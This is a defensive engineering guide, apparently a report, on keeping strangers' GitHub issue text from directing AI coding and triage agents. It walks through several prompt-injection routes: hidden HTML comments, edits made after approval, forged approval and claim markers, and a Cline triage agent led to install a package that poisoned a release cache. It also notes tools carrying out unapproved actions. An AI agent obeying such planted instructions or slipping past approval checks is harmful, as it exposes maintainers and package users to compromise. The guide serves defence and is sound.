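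An automatic classifier like Anthropic's probably wouldn't help. In the design Anthropic described, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later. The classifier also judges actions against the user's messages, so if a workflow pastes a stranger's issue into the prompt, the stranger's suggestions would presumably count as the user's wishes.

#### Rewriting it as a task

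If the maintainer rewrites the report, she has to describe the behaviour she wants:

- Ignore a full stop or space after the code in a shared link.
- Continue to check all 32 characters.
- If a link is too short, ask the visitor to get the full link from the sender.
- Add a test in which a link followed by a full stop works, and another in which a link with one wrong character fails.
- Change only the link handler and its tests.

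She may leave out the eight-character suggestion because she sees the danger or because she doesn't need it. The main advantage of rewriting is that she can keep out an attack without recognising it. The owner of Kings_Herald could have dropped the hidden request for a million points by typing out the command the user openly asked for.

Rewriting the report fails if the user's argument convinces the maintainer and she puts the suggestion in the task herself. That could even be slightly worse than approving the report as written, because a colleague reviewing the code has less reason to question a maintainer's specification.

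| What the report contains | Approved in place | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an HTML comment | Reach the agent unless she reads the raw text or software removes them | Stay behind |
| A bad fix in plain view | Reaches the agent unless she spots it | Stays behind unless she adopts it |
| Text added after she read the report | May reach the agent | Stays in the public report |
| Instructions inside a log | Reach the agent | Reach the agent if she attaches those lines |
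| A false account of what users need | Reaches the agent if she believes it | Shapes the task if she believes it |

Pasting the user's text into a new issue doesn't count as rewriting it, because that also copies any bad advice in the text. Approving a report in place is still reasonable when a colleague with write access wrote it, since that person could give the agent work anyway.

### When the text changes after approval

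Anyone who opens a GitHub issue can edit its title and description at any time. If the maintainer reads a harmless report at 10:00, the author changes it at 10:04, and the maintainer assigns it at 10:05 without rereading it, she has approved text she never saw. If approved issues wait in a queue until an overnight run, the author has hours to change them.

Security engineers call this a gap between check and use. It also occurs inside the coding tools. *Approval Laundering* (2026) reports that current tools sometimes carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

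A project can keep edits made after approval from reaching the agent by saving a copy of the text the maintainer approved and giving the agent only that copy. It can also use a content hash, a short value that a function such as SHA-256 calculates from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. A program stores the hash when the maintainer approves the report, recalculates it just before the run, and cancels the run if the two don't match.

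Several details determine whether this works:

- The program must hash the text that the maintainer saw. If it fetches the issue again after her click, it may record the attacker's version as the approved one.
- The hash must cover everything the agent will read, including the title, any comments and any attached files. Hashing a web address isn't enough, because someone can change the page behind it.
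- The agent must receive the text that the program checked. If it receives only an issue number and fetches the text itself, the gap opens again.
- The project must store the approvals where outsiders can't edit them.

Running the agent on the frozen copy is usually better, because with a hash alone, each typo a user corrected would stop the run. The hash is still useful for alerting the maintainer that a report has changed since she approved it, and a program can use the frozen copy to show her the differences. Neither measure helps if she approves a malicious report, since that report will match its hash.

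The converter's maintainer gets most of this protection by opening her own issue for each task. Outsiders can comment on the issue but can't edit her description.

### What coding agents receive on assignment

Copilot starts working as soon as someone assigns it an issue, so assignment is both the approval and the trigger. The project's own software has no time to compare hashes between approval and the start of work.

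According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot receives an issue's title, description and existing comments when someone assigns the issue to it, and doesn't see later comments. This is close to a frozen copy, but it doesn't protect against an edit made just before the assignment. The documentation also doesn't cover edits made to the issue after the assignment. An agent with a tool for reading issues could fetch the edited version, so a project should assume this can happen until it has tested for it.

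When the maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot, she can add instructions, such as which files to change and what to test. Copilot receives these along with the issue's own text, so even careful instructions don't replace the stranger's description, and she is still approving the report in place. To keep the stranger's words out of the assignment, she has to assign a different issue.

GitHub's *Pick the repository and base branch when assigning issues to Copilot* (2025) introduced the option to keep that issue in a different repository from the code. A project can keep its tasks in a private repository while Copilot works in a public one. GitHub displays a warning about this combination, which seems sensible because the public pull request might repeat details from the private task. Linear (2025), a separate issue tracker, also lets teams delegate issues to Copilot and request changes through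 comments on the pull request.

GitHub also lets maintainers assign issues to other coding agents, such as Claude and Codex. It now shows each agent's session and status under the assignee, which is a useful record of what ran. The project still needs its own record of which text the maintainer approved.

Other agents may not take the same snapshot as Copilot. The maintainer can test one by assigning it a harmless issue that will take it several minutes, then adding one made-up word to the description and another in a comment while it works. If either word appears in the session log, the agent can read text added after assignment. A single run in which neither appears is weaker evidence that it can't, since the agent may not have needed to look at the issue again.

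### How well people review requests

None of the studies below tested maintainers approving public reports. Most concern permission prompts, in which an agent asks to run a command or open a file and the user accepts or refuses. The results are still discouraging for maintainers who plan to rely on a quick look at each report.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the requests keep coming.

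Anthropic used these results to promote its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Even so, it is worrying that so many people approved obviously dangerous commands, and a bad suggestion in a bug report can be much harder to spot.

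Some evidence suggests that people examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Promoting a report is more like approving a plan, because the maintainer considers the whole job instead of one command. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they accept.

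People also approve actions that nobody asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action approved about 40% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance and saw fewer prompts, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. These participants had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, then said yes when prompted. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more selective.

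#### Do experience and awareness help?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. A maintainer who reviews code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely.

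Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, so it probably isn't just that frequent users hear about more problems and approve more actions.

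In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of changes, reported approving several kinds of sensitive action more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't represent all developers, so it can't show that inspecting diffs causes the extra care. The finding is still a good reason to show the maintainer exactly what will reach the agent.

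Many approval screens don't show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, such as running a setup script that could contain anything. An "assign" button beside an issue's title has the same weakness, because it shows neither the issue's hidden text nor the tools the agent will have.

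#### Designing the approval around these limits

The triage agent can make careless approval more likely. People tend to accept a machine's judgement with too little checking, which researchers call automation bias. A report labelled "bug" with a high confidence rating may already look half-approved, so it's better to hide the rating until the maintainer has reached her own decision. GitHub also lets her accept all of an agent's suggested changes to an issue at once. That is convenient for labels, but she should never promote reports in bulk.

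Past approvals shouldn't become permission for future ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person approving may be tired. For the same reason, a project shouldn't start approving a user's reports automatically just because the maintainer accepted the last five.

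The maintainer can also measure how well her procedure works by having a colleague occasionally file a plausible report that contains an unwanted change. The colleague makes sure that no agent can act on it. If she catches all of the first ten, she could still plausibly be missing as many as a quarter of such reports. If she misses several, the project should probably require a second person's approval for changes to passwords, permissions or releases.

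## Protecting the labels and messages that control the queue

After the converter's maintainer approves a task, she has to signal the coding agent to start, perhaps by adding a label, writing a comment or changing a database field. A busy queue has other signals too, and an attacker would have a different reason to forge each one.

| Signal | What a forged one could do |
|---|---|
| Approved, or ready | Start an agent on work that nobody chose |
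| Claimed | Keep every agent away from a task that needs doing |
| Routed to a particular agent | Give a task to an agent with more permissions |
| Skip this check | Let bad work past a safeguard |
| Pause | Stop the agents |

If outsiders can write the labels and messages that control the queue, a stranger can mark a task as approved without the maintainer, however carefully she reads and rewrites reports.

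### Hidden notes between a project's own agents

Many projects write their signals as markers, short pieces of text that their own agents or scripts look for in issues and comments. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden markers in 178 projects, two thirds of all the hidden text for AI in their census. They counted a marker only if they could identify an AI model or agent software that reads it, which excluded 502 others.

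In 986 cases a model reads the marker as an instruction, and in the other 533 ordinary software parses it. One project's script sends an issue to whichever Copilot agent is named in the marker. In another project, a workflow posts an instruction for the AI reviewer to change a pull request's title without asking for confirmation. Such notes are legitimate because of who wrote them, but they can look just like attacks, and the researchers' classifier mistook 101 of them for attacks.

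The practice grew between June and September 2026, from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and from 11 to 69 projects. Most of the increase came in the last month, with 86 findings in August and 297 in September, so it's too early to call this a steady trend. The projects are mostly small and built around agents, and the median repository has one star. These monthly figures leave out comments, where Nakibly and Babo found almost half of all the markers.

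The most worrying markers, 47 in 10 projects, record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. One gives the hash of a commit and a verdict to merge it automatically. If the software that reads this marker doesn't check who posted it, a stranger could post a copy with the hash of their own commit.

We don't know whether that would work anywhere. Nakibly and Babo didn't audit the readers' code for author checks, and they saw no attack that copied a marker a project uses. The forged triage verdict in Microsoft's repository used a format the attacker had invented. But copying a real marker would be easy, since old ones stay online. In November, 195 of the 200 the researchers sampled were still intact.

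### How a claim marker works

aidevops, a framework for running many agents at once, uses hidden comments to stop two workers from taking the same task:

1. A worker posts a claim containing a random value, its own name and the time.
2. It waits eight seconds, so that any competing claim has time to appear.
3. It reads the thread again. The first claim wins, and any other worker leaves the task alone.

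This is a sensible way to coordinate machines that may share only a GitHub thread. The random value lets a worker tell its own claim from the others.

Anyone who can comment can post a claim. If the workers don't check the author, they will leave the task to a worker that doesn't exist. A commenter might also backdate the claim, unless the software uses GitHub's timestamp for the comment instead of the time written in it.

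A fake claim is much less serious than a fake approval because it only delays work, and an expiry time would limit the delay. According to the aidevops documentation on Socket, a security company's package site, the framework already frees tasks assigned to dead workers after three hours. With the same limit on claims, a stranger would have to post eight fake ones a day to keep one issue blocked. Checking the author of each claim would stop even the first fake one from blocking the issue.

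### Who can set each signal

| Signal | Who can set it on a public GitHub project | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Comment text | Anyone who can comment | Every program that reads it must check the author |
| Label | People with the triage role or higher, issue forms and bots | It stays in place when the text changes |
| Assignment | People with the triage role or higher, issue forms and bots | Software can easily check the wrong person |
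| Check status | Accounts and apps with permission to report results | It describes code, and outsiders may influence the test |
| Field in a private system | People and bots with access to that system | A bridge may be able to change it |
| Signed approval | Whoever can use the signing key | An agent may be able to use the key |

#### Comments

In GitHub's tutorial on running approvals through issues, an approval job starts when a comment begins with `.approve`. That condition tests only the comment's text, so the workflow has to check the author separately. The tutorial stresses validation, and the IssueOps documentation for the same method specifies that an authorized user must write the comment.

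Even an author check can accept a stranger's marker if the maintainer quotes the stranger's comment to ask what it means, because the marker then appears under her name. A program should accept a command only at the very start of a comment, outside any quotation.

#### Labels

Labels are better because ordinary users can't apply them; GitHub requires at least the triage role. But people with that role can't change code, so a label that starts a coding agent gives them a power the project didn't intend. The workflow that starts the agent should check the permission of whoever applied the label. A separate workflow that removes improper labels may act too late, since the agent could already be running.

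A maintainer can easily lose this protection through issue forms. A form can list labels that GitHub adds to every issue submitted through it, even if the person submitting it couldn't apply them. This is fine for `bug`, but a form that adds `agent-ready` lets any account put work in the queue. Automation that adds `agent-ready` based on keywords has the same effect. The converter's maintainer can test for this by filing an issue through each form from an account with no rights and seeing which labels appear.

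A label also doesn't record which version of the text or code someone approved. CloudBridge's *Pull request CI and security gates* describes a `safe-to-test` label that allows tests on an outsider's pull request to run with live credentials for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A maintainer should apply such a label only after reading the code, and the approval should cover one run of that code. If the outsider pushes another commit, the maintainer needs to review the code again.

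Projects with many labels should keep a table of who or what adds and removes each one, as Conduction's *GitHub Workflow* does for its agents. In that system, a script adds the label that marks a specification as ready to build, and the program that starts the build removes it. With the table, a maintainer can notice when something other than the script added a ready label.

Automation can also get labels wrong when nobody has tampered with them. At CleverThis, a software company, a signal was supposed to pause all automation on a pull request after too many attempts. The reviewing agent stopped, but the agent writing the code carried on. The developers fixed this by putting the check in the shared code that collects tasks. They also found that their software used a label to record an attempt even when the session had timed out without a verdict.

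A label offers little protection if a model can overrule it. Every two minutes, the aidevops supervisor reads issues and sends workers to them, with no person involved. According to documentation reproduced by Socket, the supervisor is a language model that uses its judgement when a label doesn't match reality or an issue's text claims the work is complete. This helps when somebody forgot to update a label, but it also lets a stranger who writes an issue supply part of the evidence the model judges. Ordinary software should decide whether a task is approved before any model reads it.

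#### Assignments and checks

GitHub's author association describes the person who wrote an issue, not the person who assigned it. According to a comment in a workflow file hosted by Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, a check on this value would wrongly skip an outsider's issue that a maintainer had assigned. The check would also pass any issue a maintainer wrote, no matter who assigned it, which is more dangerous.

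Check statuses suit finished code. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, requires minimum test coverage. When a contributor's agent finds that it can't merge its pull request, it writes the missing tests. But a check belongs to a commit, so it can't show that the project wants an issue fixed. A passing check alone also shouldn't authorise anything, because an outsider's pull request may change the tests that produce the result.

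#### Private fields

A private queue can keep its approvals in a field that the public never sees. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes an approval step that stops a task from moving forward until a named person signs off, and the task's history records who approved it. Atlassian is promoting its own product, but this is a good arrangement for a project that already uses Jira. The account that copies customers' emails into the tracker should not have permission to move tasks past that step.

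### Signed approvals

All of these signals depend on knowing which account acted. That isn't enough when an agent works under the maintainer's own account, as an assistant in her editor often does. If that assistant follows malicious instructions in a stranger's crash report, it could post an approval that GitHub correctly attributes to her account.

A digital signature can help. The maintainer signs the approval with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that nobody has altered it. For the converter, it could work like this:

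1. She signs a record containing the repository, the issue number, a hash of the task's text, the permitted action, an expiry time and a random value for one use only.
2. A program checks the signature against a list of approvers' public keys, which the agents can't edit.
3. The program compares every field with the job it is about to start, and recalculates the hash.
4. It records the random value as used, so that nobody can start a second run by reposting the approval, and then starts the agent.

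The signature must cover every field, or an attacker could change the issue number and keep the rest. A Go package for approving agents' actions, documented on pkg.go.dev, follows this rule and can also limit an approval to one host machine. By default, though, an approval covers only the action's name and scope, so a developer who wants to limit it to one target has to add that target in another field. Otherwise, permission to start the coding agent on one issue might work for any issue.

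A valid signature proves only that somebody used the maintainer's key. An assistant that can read the key from her disk can sign anything with it. aidevops keeps one signing key where only the computer's administrator account can read it, but that key approves what the project calls source access. According to the documentation, starting its GitHub agent on an issue requires an `ai-approved` label and a comment from a trusted user.

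Tempo's *human authorization in agentic workflows* describes requiring a fingerprint when a reviewer approves a pull request. A server confirms that the approval message came from GitHub and that the review applies to the latest commit. It then sends a Touch ID prompt to the reviewer's laptop, along with details of the pull request. An agent with the reviewer's GitHub token can click "approve" but can't provide the fingerprint. Tempo uses this check for merging, and the same method could protect promotion.

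AutoGPT has a simpler way to check that a person is present. Contributors must sign a legal agreement in a browser, and the project closes their pull requests if they haven't signed within a week. GitHub notes that agents are bad at this step today, but they may improve, so the check is a weak long-term control.

For the converter, a label and a permission check are probably enough as long as the coding agent can only propose changes. A signature with a fingerprint is worth the extra work if agents use the maintainer's account and an approved task can lead to a release.

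### When agents read each other's posts

Agents also post plans, questions and results in public threads, where other agents may read them later. Suppose a stranger says that skipping the path check fixes the crash, and the converter's triage agent repeats this in a comment. The coding agent then reads the stranger's advice in a comment from the project's own bot. An author check doesn't help, because the bot did write the comment.

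As with a bridge, the account that posts a comment doesn't show whose ideas the comment contains. GitHub's specification for safe outputs therefore treats the agent as running in an untrusted context. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0004*, a proposal on how agents should work with open-source maintainers, says that bots and agents don't count as maintainers. A coding agent should follow the same rule and never treat another agent's comment as approval.

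Some projects tell their agents to read each other's messages. CleverThis requires every agent to read all higher-priority announcements, and its agents mark their messages with tags beginning `AUTO-`. This spreads urgent news quickly, but one compromised agent could reach all the others the same way. On a public tracker, a stranger could also type the tag.

It's safer for agents to exchange messages somewhere the public can't write. aidevops has a private database for task assignments and status reports, in addition to its hidden comments. The converter could use a small table recording the issue number, the commit and whether the tests passed. Its agents would still post results for users to read, but no agent would take instructions from those posts. Free-text plans would carry the same risk as a triage agent's summaries, even in a private database.

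### Filtering hidden text by author

GitHub removes all HTML comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads anything, and Nakibly and Babo found no other countermeasure in use. This removes a project's own markers along with any attacks hidden in comments. Projects also use hidden text to set up their AI reviewers, for example to ask for reviews in Japanese, and to keep agents from filling in the part of a pull request meant for a person.

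Who wrote the hidden text distinguishes attacks from markers much better than its format does. Of the 43 attacks, 30 came from someone other than the repository's owner. Accounts with no association with the project wrote 29 of those 30, and an account that no longer exists wrote the other. Accounts with no association wrote only three of the 1,519 markers. A filter that removes outsiders' hidden text would therefore have stopped nearly all of those 30 attacks and kept nearly all of the markers.

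The filter needs a list of trusted accounts because GitHub's role labels don't identify every project lead. For 299 markers, GitHub labelled the writer as a contributor, and the researchers had to check the commit history to identify that person as a project lead. A filter that kept only owners, members, collaborators and the project's bots would lose about a fifth of the markers.

When an outsider opens an issue from a project's template, GitHub copies any hidden notes in the template into the issue, so the project's own words appear under the outsider's name. The filter will remove these notes too. This usually does no harm, because notes that tell a contributor's agent how to fill in the form are no longer needed once the issue is open. If the project's own agent needs an instruction from the template, the maintainer should put it in the agent's prompt.

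The filter also doesn't stop markers typed in visible text. A script that searches a whole comment for `VERDICT: APPROVE` will find the marker whether or not GitHub displays it, so the script still has to check who wrote the comment.

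## Limiting, detecting and repairing a breach of the separation

A stranger's instruction will probably reach one of the converter's agents some day, even with careful approvals and well-protected labels. The damage will depend mostly on what that agent can access, which the maintainer decides in advance.

### What each agent should be able to do

The triage agent and the coding agent need very different rights.

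| | Triage agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | None; a separate job applies the labels | Can read the code; a separate job pushes one new branch and opens a pull request |
| Shell | None | Yes, on a machine that exists only for that run |
| Network | The model service | The model service and a short list of sites for downloading libraries |
| Secrets | None | None; invented test data where the tests need some |
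| Build cache | None | Can read but not write |
| Release credentials | None | None |
| Merge rights | None | None, and it can't approve pull requests or edit workflow files |

Nakibly and Babo recommend much the same for triage. An agent that labels issues or finds duplicates has to read issues and add labels, but it doesn't need a token that can push code, edit workflow files or merge. They also advise projects to set the token's permissions explicitly in each workflow.

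The coding agent needs a shell to run the converter and its tests. It shouldn't be able to edit workflow files, because they determine which secrets a job receives. If the maintainer merged such an edit without noticing, the agent's next run could have access to everything she had kept from it.

A list of permitted sites makes it harder to send out stolen data, but Guan's attack on Copilot showed that it isn't enough by itself. It's safer to keep nothing worth stealing on the machine. The key used to pay for the model may be an exception, because some agents' software has to hold it. The maintainer can create a key for this one job, with a low spending limit, and revoke it later without breaking anything else.

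These limits make some work harder. If the web version crashes only when it connects to a payment service, the agent can't reproduce the crash without that service's credentials. The maintainer can review the agent's fix and then test it herself with the credentials.

### Containing a bad task

Cline had restricted its triage workflow's token, but the workflow could still affect the release build through a shared cache. If the intruder took the route that Khan described, any of these limits would have blocked one step of it.

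| Link in the chain | Limit that would have cut it |
|---|---|
| A planted title gets Claude to install a package | No shell for triage |
| The triage job stores altered libraries in the shared cache | A cache that triage jobs can't write to |
| The nightly release job loads those libraries | No cache in jobs that publish |
| The nightly credentials can also publish production releases | A separate package and publisher for nightly versions |
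| The stolen npm token still works after Cline replaces its credentials | Credentials that expire soon after each run |

#### Separate caches

GitHub has since restricted cache writes for everyone. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can read the default branch's cache but not write to it if the job runs in the context of the default branch and was started by an event that non-collaborators can cause. If such a job tries to save to the cache, it gets a warning and continues.

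Opening an issue seems to meet both conditions, although GitHub doesn't name that event. So the change would probably have stopped Cline's triage job from altering the cache.

GitHub's restriction on cache writes leaves a gap for agents that read public text on a schedule. GitHub still lets scheduled and manually started jobs write to the cache, because outsiders can't start them. An agent that sorts the day's new issues every night therefore has write access to the cache, even though it reads text written by strangers.

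The maintainer can also close this gap by not using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Rizwan says Cline has done this. Releases then take a little longer to build, but a poisoned cache can no longer reach them.

GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, also suggests giving each workflow its own cache keys, the names under which it stores files. This prevents accidental sharing, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cline because, as Khan explains, code running in any workflow can write under any key. The documentation's other suggestion, to sign cached files and verify the signature before using them, is stronger as long as the triage job can't access the signing key.

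#### Separate publishing identities

Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions as a separate package, such as `@cline/nightly`, under a publisher account used for nothing else. Someone who stole the nightly credentials could then harm only the much smaller group of people who had chosen to test nightly versions, though that would still be a serious breach.

#### Short-lived credentials

The npm token Cline used for publishing had no expiry date, so it kept working until somebody revoked it. Cline now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets a workflow prove its identity to the registry and receive a temporary token. A temporary token stolen around the start of February would have expired by 17 February.

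Temporary tokens don't help while the attacker's code is running inside the publishing job. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, was already using OIDC when someone attacked it on 11 May 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* describes how the attacker exploited a workflow that ran on outsiders' pull requests, poisoned the cache, and took the temporary token from the runner's memory. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker then published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

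The attacker didn't need an AI agent for this, but the link between the cache and the release was the same as in Cline's repository. A project that can make only one of these changes soon should probably remove caches from its release jobs before replacing its tokens.

### Signs worth an alarm

The best alarms compare what happened with what somebody approved.

- The coding agent starts a run that doesn't match any promotion record. A small program can compare the two lists every few minutes. An honest bug report can't set this alarm off by itself, although a gap in the records can.
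- A new version of the package appears that nobody approved. After its incident, Cline compared every published version with the repository's tags and release runs. The same comparison, run automatically, would have flagged version 2.3.0 soon after it appeared. The program should check for a person's approval as well as for the right publishing identity, because the malicious TanStack versions carried the project's real one.
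- A job contacts an address that it has no reason to contact. GitHub (2026) includes malicious workflows that run unobserved in the pattern it sees across a year of attacks on build systems.
- A bot does something outside its normal job. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how an attacker made the first malicious commit at that company, which makes monitoring software, through its delivery bot.
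- A release job fails in a way that nobody recognises. At Cline, the cleanup step that failed without any output was one that, according to Khan, very rarely fails for innocent reasons. This happened two weeks before the unauthorised release.
- An outsider's text names the agent's tools or output fields, or contains a hidden passage that doesn't come from one of the project's templates.

Some of these alarms should pause the agents automatically. Grafana Labs dates the first malicious code on its machines to 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first bad TanStack version appeared. Nobody could have read an alert and responded in that time. Pausing a coding agent by mistake does the converter very little harm, since the task can wait until the maintainer has looked at it.

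### Why alarms on text are mostly false

It's much harder to recognise an attack from its wording. Nakibly and Babo tried searching a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. They removed the output of AI review tools and anything a repository's owner had written, which left 123 matches. Of these, 116 were false alarms:

- 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, such as "new instructions".
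- 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack.
- 12 were tests of software meant to detect or clean up such text.
- The other 22 were mostly notices against AI use, checklists and games.

The researchers' second classifier, a language model, did no better. Among the items they later reviewed by hand, it had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were among the 43 real ones. Of the rest, 830 either weren't aimed at an agent in any relevant way or came from owners testing their own systems, and 101 were projects' notes to their own agents.

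The classifier also mislabelled the other 11 real attacks as text that only steers what an AI writes. Its "attack" label was right 3% of the time and was applied to about three quarters of the known attacks. The share of all attacks it caught is probably lower, because nobody knows how many the classifiers missed completely.

The classifier saw only an item's title and hidden text, plus a few facts about the repository and author. A project can give its own detector more information, but the main difficulty is that attacks are rare. At the census's average rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless item in a thousand would produce about 3,300 false alarms for every attack.

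#### What a project can afford to check

A maintainer cares more about how many false alarms she has to read than about the proportion of false alarms. The table is based on a hypothetical detector that catches every hidden attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. For Gemini CLI, it uses the lower of the two attack rate estimates given earlier.

| Project | Items received | False alarms | Hidden attacks expected |
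|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet converter | 500 a year | 5 a year | One every 6,600 years, at the average rate |
| Gemini CLI | About 44 a day | About 3 a week | One every twelve weeks |

Either project could check this many alarms by hand. Gemini CLI's maintainers would check about 37 false alarms for each attack, which seems reasonable. At the average rate, the converter's maintainer would almost certainly never see a real attack. She should still keep the detector if it takes her five short checks a year, but she shouldn't rely on staying alert for an event she has never seen.

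A false alarm shouldn't close an issue or block its author. People who quote attacks in a bug report are often trying to warn the maintainers, and an automatic ban would drive them away.

#### Reducing the false alarms

The easiest improvement is to ignore text that comes from the project's own templates. Of the 13,141 items that the second classifier kept, 60% contained only text that GitHub had copied from those templates. The detector has to compare items with old versions of the templates as well as the current ones, because an issue opened last month may contain last month's wording.

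Nakibly and Babo recommend that projects list the hidden markers and template notes they rely on and review any hidden text that matches neither. They have published their detection tool, `ipi-scan`. The part that finds hidden text runs on a laptop without calling a model. It handled about 4,300 items a second, so it could check a year of the converter's reports in well under a second.

An alarm on tool names will be more useful in some projects than in others. Honest users of Gemini CLI have good reason to mention `run_shell_command`, a tool in the product they are reporting on, but nobody has a similar reason to mention the field names in the converter's triage form. The alarm would miss most attacks, though, since few in the census used such names.

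### Testing the boundary with harmless items

A quiet alarm may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken. The maintainer can find out which by extending her inventory test, where she sent a made-up word through each public channel. This time she also asks for something harmless but easy to recognise, such as an empty file with an invented name. She then checks that no agent created the file, that the word doesn't appear in the work queue, and that the alarms she expected went off.

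A few details make the result much more reliable:

- She should send the messages from an account with no rights in the project. The release-tag attack that Isbarov and colleagues dropped had worked only from the owner's account.
- She should try every place where an outsider can write, including titles, hidden comments, attached logs, forms and replies to an issue that she has already approved.
- She should wait until every scheduled job has run, because an agent that ignores a new issue may collect it overnight.
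- She should also promote one ordinary task that contains a different made-up word. If the agent doesn't receive that one either, the test hasn't shown that the boundary works, only that the agent wasn't running.
- In a copy of the repository, she should ask the agent itself to use a tool that isn't on its permitted list. A test like this would have revealed that Gemini CLI was ignoring Google's list because the setting had an old name.

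A tester can run most of the tests in a copy of the repository with dummy credentials. The copy won't include the support desk or chat bot, so she also has to send a few harmless messages through the live channels.

#### How many clean runs are enough

A few runs without a successful attack are weak evidence of safety. Isbarov and colleagues note that if an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%. If it succeeds all five times, the true rate could be as low as 56.6%. These figures come from the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit an observed count.

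When no run succeeds, the top of that range is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), where *n* is the number of runs and 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest true failure rate that fits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | Just under 1% |

To support a claim of under 1%, *n* has to be more than 99 × 3.84, or about 380.3, so the maintainer needs 381 clean runs. A less strict method requires 299, the smallest number of clean runs in a row that would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. Either method is fine if she chooses it before she starts. At four minutes a run, which is how long one of the attacks on GitHub took, 381 runs would use about 25 hours of runner time.

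If one run fails, she should fix the cause and start counting again. One failure in 381 means she has found a working attack, so she shouldn't report it as a success rate of 99.7%.

A few test runs can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time. When Isbarov and colleagues tried to influence a review through a pull request's description on Hugging Face, the attack worked in one of five runs. If its true success rate is 20%, all five runs would fail about a third of the time.

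#### When more runs don't help

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but sending one email 381 times mostly tests that email. When comparing simulators with live tests, Isbarov and colleagues counted five repeats of the same attack route as one observation. Counted that way, 76 different messages sent five times each would be 76 observations rather than 380, and the highest rate consistent with the results would be 4.8%.

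Repeating a test is even less useful for ordinary software. A program that checks whether an account has write access should give the same answer every time, so the maintainer learns more by trying different accounts and events. She needs many runs only where a model's decision affects the result.

Even if the true success rate of an attack is only 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

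Results also go out of date. Isbarov and colleagues warn that a vendor's patch can close a route they found, and that each new way of configuring an agent may open another. The converter's maintainer should therefore repeat the short version of her test after every change to a workflow, bridge or agent version.

### Repairing a breach

Suppose an alarm shows that the converter's coding agent ran on a task that nobody promoted. The maintainer doesn't know yet whether the cause was a misconfigured label or an attack. She should treat it as an attack until she finds out, because the first steps of the response are easy to undo.

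#### Stop the trigger

A maintainer who suspects a breach disables the workflow that starts the agent, cancels any waiting runs, and suspends the bots and apps that the agents use. She saves the logs and a copy of the suspicious text where no agent reads them. She can leave the public channel open so that users can still report crashes and a person can answer them.

Grafana Labs' security team learned of its breach from a ransom demand, 43 hours after the attacker began copying repositories. That delay is a good argument for the alarm on unusual bot activity. The company suspended all its GitHub apps about three and a half hours after it confirmed the breach, when the attacker had been copying repositories for more than two days.

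#### Revoke the credentials and check that they fail

In three incidents in 2026, a project replaced its credentials, believed it had finished, and had missed something.

| Project | Replaced its credentials | What the attacker did next |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 9 February | Published an unauthorised version on 17 February |
| Trivy | 1 March | Published a malicious version and redirected version tags on 19 March |
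| Grafana Labs | 11 May | Made a malicious commit on 14 May, then copied the company's repositories |

Aqua Security, which makes the security scanner Trivy, acknowledges that its first replacement of credentials was incomplete. According to Mondoo's entry on the incident, the team revoked the old credentials over a few days rather than all at once. An attacker with one working token could have used it during that time to read the new secrets as the team created them.

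The order of the work therefore matters. For the converter, it could go like this:

1. List every credential that the affected jobs could reach, including those they could reach through another workflow.
2. Delete the build caches. A poisoned cache could otherwise hand the new credentials to the attacker at the next release.
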